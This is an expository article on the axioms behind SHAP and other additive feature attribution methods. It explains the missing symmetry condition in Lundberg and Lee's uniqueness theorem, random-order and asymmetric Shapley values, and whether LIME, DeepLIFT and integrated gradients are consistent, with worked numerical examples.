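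- *Restricted consistency*: for $i$ in $P$, if $\Delta'_i(S)\ge\Delta_i(S)$ for every $S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}$, then $\phi_i(f',x)\ge\phi_i(f,x)$.

The rule is the Shapley value of the present features, and its uniqueness follows from Young's theorem.

The restriction on symmetry is necessary because symmetry over all $M$ features is incompatible with local accuracy and missingness, as his example with one present and one absent feature showed.

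Van Batenburg restricts consistency for a different reason. He argues that if absent features are not supposed to matter, it makes no sense for a condition on attributions to depend on what the model would do if they were present. The restricted version is the stronger property because its premise requires fewer inequalities, so it applies to more pairs of models.

The theorem would still hold with Property 3 as Lundberg and Lee wrote it, though. Suppose features 1 and 2 are present and feature 3 is absent. We can show that outputs with feature 3 switched on have no effect on the attributions:

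- First, raise the output for $\{1,2,3\}$ and leave everything else as it was. None of the contributions of features 1 and 2 falls, so by consistency neither feature can lose credit. Their credits must still sum to $f_x(\{1,2\})-f_x(\varnothing)$, which has not changed, so neither can gain credit either.
- Next, raise the output for $\{1,3\}$. Feature 2's contribution to $\{1,3\}$ falls, but the first step showed that its credit does not depend on this contribution. Feature 2's credit therefore stays the same, and since the total is fixed, so does feature 1's.
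- The same argument works for $\{2,3\}$ and then for $\{3\}$.

With more features, the argument again runs from the largest subsets to the smallest. The outputs for subsets containing absent features don't affect the attributions. We can therefore change them in both models so that adding an absent feature never changes the output. If the inequalities hold for subsets of the present features, they then hold for all subsets, so the original Property 3 implies the restricted version. Restricting consistency simplifies the proof, but the only condition that has to be added to Theorem 1 is symmetry among the present features.

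### How the error came to light

The three published conference reviews of Lundberg and Lee's paper do not mention the claim about symmetry, although one reviewer did find a mistake elsewhere in the supplement, in an algorithm for computing the Shapley values of a maximum. The reviewer's example was the maximum of two inputs, 10 and 6, with reference values of 9 and 0. The second input never affects the maximum, so the correct Shapley values are 1 and 0, but the algorithm gave the second input 3.

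The same reviewer called the proof of a different theorem in the supplement "incomplete and hastily written" and later reported that the problems had been corrected. Another reviewer described the paper as "technically sound with detailed proofs". A third found the properties intuitive but thought local accuracy might be too restrictive.

Fisher's comment identifies the error, gives the fixed-order counterexample and extends it to any weighted average of orders. The comment is undated but cites 2020 work on COVID-19. Fisher contacted Lundberg and Lee while writing it, reports several helpful discussions and thanks Lundberg by name. The comment cites their errata only for the misprint in the Shapley formula.

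Lee (2022) listed symmetry among the fairness axioms for the Shapley value in slides for a University of Washington lecture. The slides give students the condition that the 2017 theorem left out, but they don't amount to a correction of the theorem, because the list is the standard one from game theory.

Van Batenburg's proof appeared in an October 2025 bachelor's thesis supervised by Tim van Erven. Besides the counterexample, the thesis contains the full proof of the repaired theorem, which the original paper did not provide.

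The original claim still appears, for example, in Molnar's textbook chapter and *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*. The error does not affect the numbers that SHAP software produces, because the software estimates Shapley values whether or not the theorem is true. That may be one reason the error has been easy to overlook.

Sarpong and Commey also leave symmetry out of the SHAP theorem, and they refer readers to the 2017 paper for the proof. Their survey does include symmetry when it states Shapley's own theorem, and it urges researchers to report the mathematical assumptions behind their attributions.

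The survey's running example refutes the three-property version. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Sarpong and Commey give each feature a Shapley value of ½, because neither has any effect without the other. A rule that always adds $x_1$ first instead gives $x_1$ a value of 0 and $x_2$ a value of 1. This rule satisfies local accuracy and consistency. It also satisfies the survey's version of missingness, because a feature that equals its baseline value never changes the output, so it gets zero.

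## Which attributions satisfy the three properties if symmetry is dropped?

Fixed-order attribution has all three properties, and so does any weighted average of fixed-order attributions. To build one, give each order $\pi$ of the present features a weight $w(\pi)$, with no weight negative and a total of 1. Feature $i$ then gets

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[f_x(B_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-f_x(B_i^\pi)\bigr],$$

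where $B_i^\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Absent features get zero. Game theorists call these rules *random-order values*, because $\phi_i$ is the average marginal contribution of feature $i$ if someone draws the order at random with probabilities $w(\pi)$. Equal weights give the Shapley value.

Fisher proves that every choice of weights satisfies the three properties. In each order the credits sum to $f(x)-f_x(\varnothing)$, so their weighted averages do too. If none of a feature's marginal contributions falls from one model to another, its credit doesn't fall in any order. Its weighted average credit therefore doesn't fall either, because the weights are non-negative. The only restriction is that the weights must be the same for every model.

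The COVID-19 example has three facts and therefore six orders:

| Order | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| cough, fever, swab | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| cough, swab, fever | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| fever, cough, swab | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| fever, swab, cough | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| swab, cough, fever | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| swab, fever, cough | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| equal weights | −0.033 | 0.072 | 0.842 |

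Every row sums to 0.88, apart from rounding. Fisher suggests that an analyst who knows swabs rarely come first might give less weight to the two orders that start with the swab. If we drop those two orders and average the other four, the attributions are −0.04, 0.0875 and 0.8325, so the fever gets more credit and the swab slightly less.

A random-order value always lies between a feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. In this example, fever's range is narrow, from 0.03 to 0.10, and the swab gets by far the largest value whatever the weights. The choice of weights matters much more for the sickness score, where fever's value can be anywhere from −3 to 5.

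### Are there any other solutions?

Not every solution is a weighted average of this kind, though Fisher leaves the question open. The offsets that gave credit to eye colour, a null player, keep all three properties, but no weighted average of marginal contributions can give credit to a null player. Khmelnitskaya (1999), *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, had already given an example. It starts from a fixed order of $n$ players, gives one player an extra $(n-1)/n$ and takes $1/n$ from each of the others.

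If we also require additivity, only the random-order values satisfy the three properties. This follows from a theorem that Robert Weber published in 1988. As Besner (2019) states it in *Parallel axiomatizations of weighted and multiweighted Shapley values*, the random-order values are exactly the rules that satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, and that give no player a negative payoff when adding a player never lowers what a group earns.

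Consistency and additivity together imply the last two conditions. An additive rule gives every player zero in the zero game, since adding that game to itself changes nothing. By consistency, null players therefore get zero in every game, as in Young's proof. Consistency also gives a player whose contributions are never negative at least what it gets in the zero game, so its payoff is not negative.

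Without additivity there are more solutions, even if null players get nothing. For two features, one such solution adds a quarter of the absolute value of the interaction to feature 1's Shapley value and subtracts the same amount from feature 2's. The interaction in the sickness score is −8, so fever gets 1 + 2 = 3 and cough gets 1 − 2 = −1, which still add up to 2.

To check consistency, suppose feature 1 contributes $p$ on its own and $q$ after feature 2. The interaction is $q-p$, so feature 1 gets

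$$\frac{p+q}{2}+\frac{|q-p|}{4}=\frac34\max(p,q)+\frac14\min(p,q).$$

If neither $p$ nor $q$ falls, neither the larger nor the smaller of them can fall, so feature 1's credit can't fall. The same argument applies to feature 2, which gets a quarter of its larger contribution and three quarters of its smaller one.

This rule isn't additive. In a pure interaction game with a total of 8, it gives 6 to feature 1 and 2 to feature 2. With a total of −8, it gives them −2 and −6. The two games sum to the zero game, where both features should get zero, but their credits from the two games sum to 4 and −4. In effect, the rule changes the weights on the two feature orders according to the sign of the interaction.

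### Every solution for two features

With two features we can find all the solutions, provided the rule covers every game. As before, write $a$ and $b$ for what the features contribute on their own and $c$ for their interaction. By consistency, feature 1's credit depends only on $a$ and $c$, which determine its marginal contributions, and feature 2's credit depends only on $b$ and $c$. The credits must sum to $a+b+c$. If $a$ rises by 1, feature 2's credit stays the same, so feature 1's credit must rise by exactly 1. The credits therefore have the form

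$$\phi_1=a+s(c),\qquad \phi_2=b+c-s(c)$$

for some function $s$, which says how much of the interaction goes to feature 1.

Raising $c$ while $a$ and $b$ stay the same raises one marginal contribution of each feature and lowers none. By consistency, neither $s(c)$ nor $c-s(c)$ can fall as $c$ rises. In other words, the slope of $s$ must lie between 0 and 1. Any function that meets this condition gives a consistent rule. Here are some of them, with fever as feature 1:

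| Rule | $s(c)$ | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $c/2$ | 1 | 1 |
| fever always first | $0$ | 5 | −3 |
| fever first in a quarter of cases | $3c/4$ | −1 | 3 |
| Shapley value with an offset of 1 | $c/2+1$ | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value with a quarter of the absolute interaction | $c/2+\lvert c\rvert/4$ | 3 | −1 |
| smaller contribution to fever, larger to cough | $\min(c,0)$ | −3 | 5 |

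The last rule comes from Khmelnitskaya's paper. Besner has another rule, which gives feature 1 a third of a negative interaction but half of a positive one. It therefore agrees with the Shapley value on every model whose two features reinforce each other.

The null-player axiom requires $s(0)=0$, which rules out the offsets but still allows the curved and kinked functions. Additivity requires $s$ to be a straight line through zero, and symmetry requires it to be $c/2$.

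### A theorem that its author withdrew

Khmelnitskaya claimed in 1999 that, for three or more players, the random-order values are the only rules that satisfy efficiency, marginality, the null-player axiom and a monotonicity condition. Under the monotonicity condition, a player's payoff must not fall if the groups containing that player earn more and the other groups earn the same. Together with marginality, this condition amounts to consistency. She claimed that adding the null-player axiom, which gives null players nothing, rules out non-linear solutions.

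The theorem is false, and Khmelnitskaya (2009) withdrew it in an erratum. The counterexample is a rule from her own paper. She had presented it as violating marginality, to show that the theorem needed that condition, but it satisfies marginality and all the other conditions. The rule adds all but two players in a fixed order, then takes a weighted average over the two possible orders of the last pair, with weights that change smoothly with the interaction between them.

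This also refutes the earlier claim about Young's proof that an efficient rule meeting Khmelnitskaya's other conditions must be additive even without symmetry. Young's rule is linear only because he assumes symmetry.

The two-feature rule gives a similar counterexample. In the COVID-19 case, the lack of a cough is always added first and gets −0.05. Once that fact is known, the fever contributes 0.10 on its own and the swab 0.88, and their interaction is −0.05. Their Shapley values in this smaller game are 0.075 and 0.855. Moving a quarter of the absolute interaction, 0.0125, from the swab to the fever gives 0.0875 and 0.8425. The three credits sum to 0.88, null players would get nothing, and consistency holds for the same reason as before.

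Khmelnitskaya also proposed replacing the null-player axiom with *covariance*. Under covariance, multiplying a game by a positive number multiplies the payoffs by that number, and adding a fixed amount for each player adds that amount to the player's payoff. The rule just described also satisfies covariance, so the result still fails with this replacement.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017) dropped symmetry because they thought they could derive it. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) dropped it on purpose in *Asymmetric Shapley values* so that explanations could reflect which features cause which. Their method is a random-order value with weights based on causal knowledge.

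Frye and colleagues use conditional averages for absent features, which often makes two features interchangeable because each determines the other, as when one is a copy. Symmetry then splits the credit equally between them. Frye and colleagues argue that if we know one feature causes the other, we might want to give all the credit to the cause.

*Asymmetric Shapley Values* proposes two ways to weight the orders in which features are added. The *distal* version gives equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and no weight to the others. A cause then gets credit for all the information it gives about the output before its effects are known. The *proximate* version puts effects first, so a cause gets credit only for the information it adds once they are known. Neither version needs a complete causal graph. If we know only that age comes before everything else,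 we can put age first and average equally over the orders of the remaining features. With no causal knowledge, both versions reduce to the Shapley value.

In the copied-feature example, where the model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, the conditional Shapley values are 0.25 each. The distal version gives all 0.5 to $x_1$ if $x_1$ causes $x_2$. But if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, it gives all 0.5 to $x_2$ and nothing to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses. This may be a good explanation of why the model produced that output, but it is misleading about what the model does.

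The random-order values are not the only ones that satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom, although Frye and colleagues say that their values uniquely satisfy these axioms, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, repeats the claim. Besner gives a two-player rule that adds twice the interaction to one player's own contribution and subtracts the interaction from the other's. This rule satisfies all three axioms but violates consistency, because $s(c)=2c$ is too steep. On the sickness score, it gives fever −11 and cough 13. The uniqueness claim becomes correct if consistency is added to the three axioms.

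### What the experiments showed

In their experiments, Frye and colleagues average the credits over a whole dataset, always explaining the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The averages then add up to the model's gain in accuracy over using no features. (Accuracy here means how often one would be right by drawing answers at random from the model's predicted probabilities.)

The first experiment used census records. A neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the distal weights kept only the orders that put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which is one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. This is probably because sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which share the credit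 when all orders count equally. The result shows how much the order matters, but it can't show which order is better because nobody knows the correct attributions for the census data.

The second experiment did have a known answer. Frye and colleagues generated two sets of university admissions data. In the first, men were admitted more often, 62% against 38%, but only because women mostly applied to the more competitive department. In the second, men also benefited from referrals that were not recorded in the data. Frye and colleagues put department before gender to test whether gender affected admission other than through the choice of department. Gender's average credit was zero for the model trained on the first dataset and clearly above zero for the model trained on the second. Ordinary Shapley values gave gender some credit in both cases, so they couldn't distinguish fair admissions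 from unfair ones.

In the third experiment, a network classified one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps, as showing a seizure or not. When the asymmetric values were computed with the steps in time order, the credit fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. The Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. Frye and colleagues prefer the more concentrated explanation. But each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of a longer episode, so the first steps are not special, and reversing the order would probably have concentrated the credit at the end. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the ordering, because the Shapley values used marginal averages and the asymmetric values used conditional ones.

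The last experiment is the most convincing. If the features arrive in a fixed order, the credits of the first $t$ features add up to the accuracy the model gains from those features alone. Frye and colleagues checked this by training a separate classifier for each $t$ on the first $t$ steps of the recordings, and the accuracies closely matched the running totals. Someone deciding how many measurements to collect could use these totals instead of training many models. Shapley values don't have this interpretation, because they average contributions over many orders.

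### Should symmetry be required?

The main argument for symmetry is that without it, whoever chooses the feature order can choose which features get credit. Suppose a lender's model uses only a protected characteristic, and postcode duplicates it exactly in the data. With conditional averages, putting postcode first gives the protected characteristic no credit. The admissions test has the same weakness, because someone has to decide which features count as legitimate routes from gender to admission. Declaring a close proxy for gender legitimate would let an unfair model pass.

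Frye and colleagues accept that wrong causal assumptions would undo the benefits, and they ask users to have a domain expert verify them first. They regard this responsibility as a necessary part of the method's flexibility. The *shapr* package, which now computes asymmetric Shapley values, makes the assumptions visible by requiring the user to specify the causal ordering. An auditor can ask to see that ordering and, if they disagree with it, rerun the calculation with another.

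The case against symmetry is that equal weights are also a choice, and sometimes a strange one. Fisher gives the example of a doctor diagnosing a broken arm from a physical examination and an X-ray. The examination may change the doctor's estimate a great deal if it comes first, as it nearly always does in practice, but hardly at all after the X-ray. Equal weights give half the weight to the order with the X-ray first, and so can understate what examinations contribute. Cost can also be a reason for unequal weights.

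A defender of symmetry can answer that the doctor's question is about medical practice rather than about the model. To show what the examination adds when it comes first, we can report that one marginal contribution and state the order it comes from. Averaging over orders is for cases where we have no particular order in mind. This reply seems right, but it implies that the Shapley value is the wrong number for the doctor's question.

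The causal argument is weaker than the argument from measurement order, because causal knowledge can go into $f_x$ instead of the weights. Causal Shapley values do this and still satisfy symmetry. They can give all the credit to $x_1$ in the copied-feature example because the two features are no longer interchangeable under the new $f_x$. Even a perfect $f_x$ describes only what each test adds in each order, so how often doctors examine a patient before ordering an X-ray has to go into the weights.

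Weighted Shapley values are a compromise between equal treatment and complete freedom. According to Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2022), Shapley discussed them in 1953 as a way to allow for differences between players that the game leaves out. Each player has a positive weight, and the members of a group share its interaction term, whether positive or negative, in proportion to their weights. If fever has weight 3 and cough has weight 1, fever's share of the interaction of −8 is −6 and cough's is −2, so their attributions are −1 and 3.

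These weighted values also help with whether some variation of symmetry would lead to different weights on the orders, a question Fisher leaves open. Besner quotes a 2019 theorem by André Casajus about pairs of players who each contribute nothing without the other. Symmetry requires such players to get equal payoffs, but Casajus requires only that their payoffs have the same sign or both be zero. Together with efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, this weaker condition leaves exactly the values with positive weights. It rules out a fixed order, which gives the whole interaction to whichever player comes last, but it doesn't determine the weights.

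Fisher thinks it may be easier to choose the weights on the orders directly than to look for an axiom that implies them. He still considers equal weights a reasonable default for debugging, where the aim is to find out when and why a model performs badly and there may be no natural order to follow.

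## What do LIME, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation have in common?

LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation work very differently, but Lundberg and Lee argued that all three belong to the class in Definition 1 because each produces a constant plus one number per feature. They argued the same for three methods that already used Shapley values, and could then apply their uniqueness theorem to the whole class.

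To place a method in the class, they had to say what its mapping $h_x$ does when a feature is absent:

| Method | What a 0 in the simplified input does | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | sets a word's count to zero, or replaces an image patch with an average of its neighbours | comes from the fit |
| DeepLIFT | sets the feature to a reference value that the user chooses | output at the reference input |
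| Layer-wise relevance propagation | sets the feature to zero | not stated |
| Shapley regression values | leaves the feature out of a retrained model | output of the model with no features |
| Shapley sampling values | averages the output over values from the training data | not stated |
| Quantitative input influence | nearly the same as Shapley sampling values | not stated |

Lundberg and Lee don't write out a mapping for the last two. For relevance propagation, they rely on Shrikumar et al., who introduced DeepLIFT and had described relevance propagation as DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation fixed at zero.

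Shapley regression values don't quite fit the definitions. The mapping $h_x$ should produce different inputs for one model, but here each combination of zeros and ones selects a different model, trained on a different set of features. The values do fit if we treat all these models as a single model that accepts missing values.

### Any list of numbers will do

Definition 1 restricts only the form of an explanation. Suppose a method numbers the features alphabetically without using the model, giving cough 1 and fever 2, with a constant of 0. Its explanation, $g(z')=z'_{\text{cough}}+2z'_{\text{fever}}$, has the required form, so the method is an additive feature attribution method.

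Lundberg and Lee write that local methods are meant to keep $g(z')$ close to $f(h_x(z'))$ when $z'$ is close to $x'$, but they left this out of their definition of additive feature attribution methods.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a later definition for scores that measure a feature's importance across a whole dataset. It requires the constant plus the scores of the present features to approximate the set function, and it groups methods by the subsets of features for which the approximation is good. For some methods, these are the subsets with at most one feature missing, and for others, the subsets with at most one present. Methods that use Shapley values take every subset into account.

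The same idea works for a single prediction. Here are four additive explanations of the sickness score:

| Explanation (constant; fever, cough) | Neither | Fever only | Cough only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Remove one symptom at a time (8; −3, −3) | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Add one symptom at a time (0; 5, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Shapley values (0; 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
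| Alphabetical order (0; 2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The second and third rows each match the score in three cases and miss by 8 in the fourth. The Shapley values match in only two cases, but miss by 4 in each of the other two. All of these explanations satisfy Definition 1.

LIME approximates $f_x$ by running the model on many simplified inputs and fitting a linear function to the outputs, giving more weight to inputs near $x'$. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation instead trace one output back through the network. They never run the model on inputs where only some features are present, or compare $g$ with it there. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 simplified inputs, and DeepLIFT makes $g$ match the model at just two of them, the reference (all zeros) and the input itself (all ones).

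In their 2016 workshop paper, Lundberg and Lee made the stronger claim that DeepLIFT's values are the Shapley values of a linearised version of the network. If so, the methods estimate the same quantity as well as sharing an additive form. For a linear model with a fixed baseline, the Shapley values are easy to compute because $f_x$ is already additive and $g$ can match it everywhere. For other models, the accuracy of the approximation has to be checked.

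The common format still lets us compare explanations from different methods feature by feature, in the same units, and check whether each one adds up to the output. Sarpong and Commey call it the "common language" of LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and integrated gradients, which differ in how they compute the coefficients.

Describing the methods in a common form also makes hidden choices, such as the baseline, easier to find. In Sarpong and Commey's running example, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), integrated gradients assigns ½ to each feature with a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$ with a baseline of (1, 0). They conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share such choices.

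### Other ways to group the methods

Attempts to group methods by how they work have tended to separate LIME from the other two. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) covers 26 methods that remove features and measure the effect. It describes each method by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines (such as a prediction or the error), and how it summarises the results. Because these choices are independent, Covert, Lundberg and Lee could combine them to create and compare more than 60 new methods. The 26 methods include LIME but not DeepLIFT or relevance propagation, although Lundberg and Lee had grouped all three together in 2017.

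Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that a common version of DeepLIFT and one of relevance propagation both amount to backpropagation with a modified rule for the slope. Backpropagation calculates a network's slopes layer by layer. LIME doesn't work this way because it uses only the model's outputs.

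Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju proposed a third grouping, local function approximation, in 2022. According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), it covers eight methods that approximate the model near $x$ with a simpler function. The methods differ only in what they count as near and how they measure the error. The eight include LIME and integrated gradients, so a method based on slopes can belong in the same group as LIME. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation are not among the eight.

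Recent papers use Lundberg and Lee's term "additive feature attribution methods" more narrowly than their definition allows. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) applies it to LIME and SHAP but puts DeepLIFT in a separate group of methods that track how the output changes as the input moves away from a reference state. *GFGE* (2026) describes LIME and SHAP as instances of one modular scheme but cautions that fitting the scheme is no evidence that a method's explanations are good. Fitting Definition 1 is no evidence of this either.

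Another approach is to compare how methods divide up the parts of a model. Deng and colleagues' unification of fourteen methods, which *GRALIS* (2026) cites, uses Taylor interactions. A Taylor expansion writes a smooth function as a sum of terms, some involving one feature and others several. For the earlier example $(x_1+x_2)^3$, with a baseline of zero and an input of (5, 1), the terms are:

| Term | Value | Integrated gradients ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Shapley value ($x_1$, $x_2$) |
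|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^3$ | 125 | 125, 0 | 125, 0 |
| $3x_1^2x_2$ | 75 | 50, 25 | 37.5, 37.5 |
| $3x_1x_2^2$ | 15 | 5, 10 | 7.5, 7.5 |
| $x_2^3$ | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| total | 216 | 180, 36 | 170, 46 |

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both use Definition 1's format, and each method's attributions add up to 216. They differ here only because integrated gradients divides each term in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the features involved.

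### Not Shapley, therefore inconsistent?

Fixed-order attribution is a counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's conclusion that every method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency. If we add symmetry as a condition of the theorem, a method not based on Shapley values may violate symmetry instead.

The symmetry requirement matters most for DeepLIFT. Lundberg and Lee said that DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy and missingness, and inferred that only Shapley values could make it consistent as well. But it could also be consistent without Shapley values if it violated symmetry. They said only that LIME's usual settings don't recover the Shapley values and that LIME therefore violates "local accuracy and/or consistency", but it could violate symmetry instead.

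The comparison also has to use the right $f_x$. In the copied-feature example, marginal and conditional averages give different Shapley values, but each calculation satisfies all the properties for its own set function.

Some methods differ from the Shapley value only because they violate local accuracy. *Occlusion* removes one feature at a time and records the change in the output. On the sickness score, it gives each symptom −3, for a total of −6 instead of 2. The Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every subset, comes much closer to the correct total. In Fisher's COVID-19 example, it gives −0.035 to the lack of a cough, 0.07 to the fever and 0.84 to the swab, for a total of 0.875 instead of 0.88. Covert and colleagues point out that both methods satisfy symmetry and give null players zero. Both are also consistent, because their scores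 are marginal contributions or averages of them with non-negative weights.

In Sarpong and Commey's table of methods and axioms, a blank means that a method does not generally satisfy the axiom. The consistency column is blank for LIME, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and integrated gradients. It is also mistakenly blank for occlusion, which is consistent in the one-feature-at-a-time form.

One input is enough to show that a method violates local accuracy, if the attributions and the base value don't add up to the model's output. To show that a method violates symmetry, we need one model in which two interchangeable features get different credit. To show that it violates consistency, we always need two models, because consistency compares a feature's attributions across models.

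### A test with two models

If two models have the same $f_x$, a consistent method must give them the same attributions. This consequence of consistency is easy to test.

To use the test, we fix the input and the mapping $h_x$, find two models that agree on all the simplified inputs, and apply the method to both. If any feature's attribution differs, the method is inconsistent. We don't have to assume symmetry or calculate any Shapley values.

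Integrated gradients fails this test. Take the models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Replacing absent features with their baseline values gives the same outputs for both:

| Features present | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1^2x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

A consistent method must therefore give both models the same attributions. But integrated gradients gives (½, ½) for the first and (⅔, ⅓) for the second, because it also uses the slopes between the baseline and the input. Each pair sums to 1, so integrated gradients satisfies local accuracy but violates consistency.

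Integrated gradients satisfies *implementation invariance*, which requires equal attributions for two networks that compute the same function everywhere. Consistency (Property 3) is stricter because it requires equal attributions even if the models agree only on the simplified inputs. A user who cares about the model's behaviour between those points may reasonably reject consistency.

Van Batenburg proves a slightly wider version of the test, in which the two set functions may also differ by a constant. RISE, a method for images that scores a feature by the average output over random subsets that include it, fails this version. If each symptom is present half the time, RISE gives fever and cough 3.5 each on the sickness score. Adding 10 to every output raises both scores to 13.5, although no marginal contribution changes.

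A method can pass the test and still violate consistency. The equal split of $f(x)-f_x(\varnothing)$ always passes because it depends only on $f_x$, but it violates consistency in the example of the changed sickness score.

LIME samples simplified inputs at random, so two runs on the same model can give different attributions. To rule out sampling error, we have to compare LIME's exact solutions. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation use the network's internal layers, so for them the two models we compare can even be the same function built in two different ways.

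## Which of the properties does LIME break?

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME's attributions generally violate local accuracy. Whether they also violate consistency depends on the version of the method.

To explain the output for an input $x$, LIME goes through four steps:

1. It switches off randomly chosen features of $x'$, which gives a set of simplified inputs $z'$.
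2. It turns each $z'$ into a real input $h_x(z')$ and runs the model on it.
3. It gives each sample a weight $\pi_x(z')$ that shrinks with the sample's distance from $x$. The weighting function is known as the *kernel*.
4. It chooses the linear explanation $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z'}\pi_x(z')\,\bigl[f(h_x(z'))-g(z')\bigr]^2+\Omega(g),$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the explanation simple. In the original version, the penalty allows at most $K$ features to have non-zero attributions. The lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, selects the $K$ features, and ordinary least squares then finds their attributions. According to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, the standard software for images instead uses a ridge penalty, which makes all the coefficients slightly smaller.

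LIME satisfies missingness. Its sampling only switches features off, so a feature absent from the input is 0 in every sample, and the regularization penalty sets its coefficient to zero.

### The sickness score

Leaving out the penalty and including every simplified input once, instead of sampling, isolates the effect of the regression. For the sickness score, the explanation then has three adjustable numbers to fit four outputs (0, 5, 5 and 2).

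Suppose the kernel gives weight $w_0$ to the case with no symptoms, $w_1$ to each case with one, and $w_2$ to the case with both. Least squares spreads the misfit so that weight times error has the same size in all four cases, with opposite signs for one symptom and for none or both. If $c$ is the interaction, the error for both symptoms (the model's output minus the explanation's) is

$$\frac{c/w_2}{D},\qquad D=\frac1{w_0}+\frac2{w_1}+\frac1{w_2}.$$

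With equal weights, $D=4$ and the error is −8/4 = −2, so the explanation predicts 4 when the actual score is 2. Here are the results for three kernels:

| Weights (none, one, both) | Constant | Fever | Cough | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 3.56 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 2.89 |
| 0.0003, 0.50, 1 (LIME's default for images) | 7.99 | −2.99 | −2.99 | 2.003 |

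None of these explanations satisfies local accuracy, which requires a constant of 0 and a prediction of 2. The default kernel's prediction is very close to 2, but the kernel gives almost no weight to the case with no symptoms, so its constant is almost 8. Its attributions are nearly the same as those from removing one symptom at a time.

Consistency holds for all three kernels. If a feature contributes $p$ on its own and $q$ after the other feature, its coefficient is

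$$(1-\lambda)\,p+\lambda\,q,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1/w_0+1/w_1}{D}.$$

The kernel doesn't depend on the model, so $\lambda$ is the same for every model. Since $\lambda$ also lies between 0 and 1, the coefficient is a fixed weighted average of the two marginal contributions and is therefore consistent. With two features, then, exact LIME without a penalty violates only local accuracy.

LIME in this form also satisfies symmetry, because the kernel treats the two symptoms alike. The theorem with symmetry added therefore applies to it, and Lundberg and Lee's conclusion about it was right.

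### Three or more features

Garreau and Mardaoui derived a formula for LIME's coefficients on images when the number of samples is very large. The coefficients are linear in the model, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports the same for text.

LIME can violate local accuracy by much more when there are more features. One of Garreau and Mardaoui's test models outputs 1 if every pixel in a given shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. If the shape covers $p$ patches of the image, LIME gives each patch a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. With four patches, the coefficients are about 1/8 each and sum to about 1/2, whereas the Shapley values are 1/4 each and sum to 1. If all subsets had equal weight, LIME's linear model would predict only 5/16 for an image where the test model outputs 1.

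A kernel preserves consistency for any number of features if each extra feature present multiplies the weight by the same factor $r$. The regression then gives each feature its average marginal contribution when every other feature is independently present with probability $r/(1+r)$. For example, weights 1, 2 and 4 give a probability of 2/3. Equal weights give a probability of 1/2, which produces the Banzhaf value. Garreau and Mardaoui find the same value in the limit of a very wide kernel.

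The default kernel for images isn't of this kind. If $a$ of the $M$ patches are present, its weight is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{a/M}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad \nu=0.25.$$

For three features, this gives about 0.0003, 0.24, 0.76 and 1 as $a$ goes from 0 to 3. Add eye colour to the sickness score as a feature that the model ignores, and apply the formula to the original score and to the revised one, where both symptoms together give 4:

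| Model | Fever | Cough | Eye colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness score | −1.15 | −1.15 | −0.064 |
| Revised score | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.048 |

Eye colour's marginal contributions are zero in both models, so consistency requires it to get the same credit in each. The default kernel gives it different credit, which violates consistency. The regression can't represent the interaction between fever and cough, and under the default kernel's weights it can reduce its error slightly by giving eye colour a small coefficient. If the weights instead grew by a constant factor with each additional feature switched on, features would be switched on and off independently, and giving eye colour a coefficient would not reduce the error.

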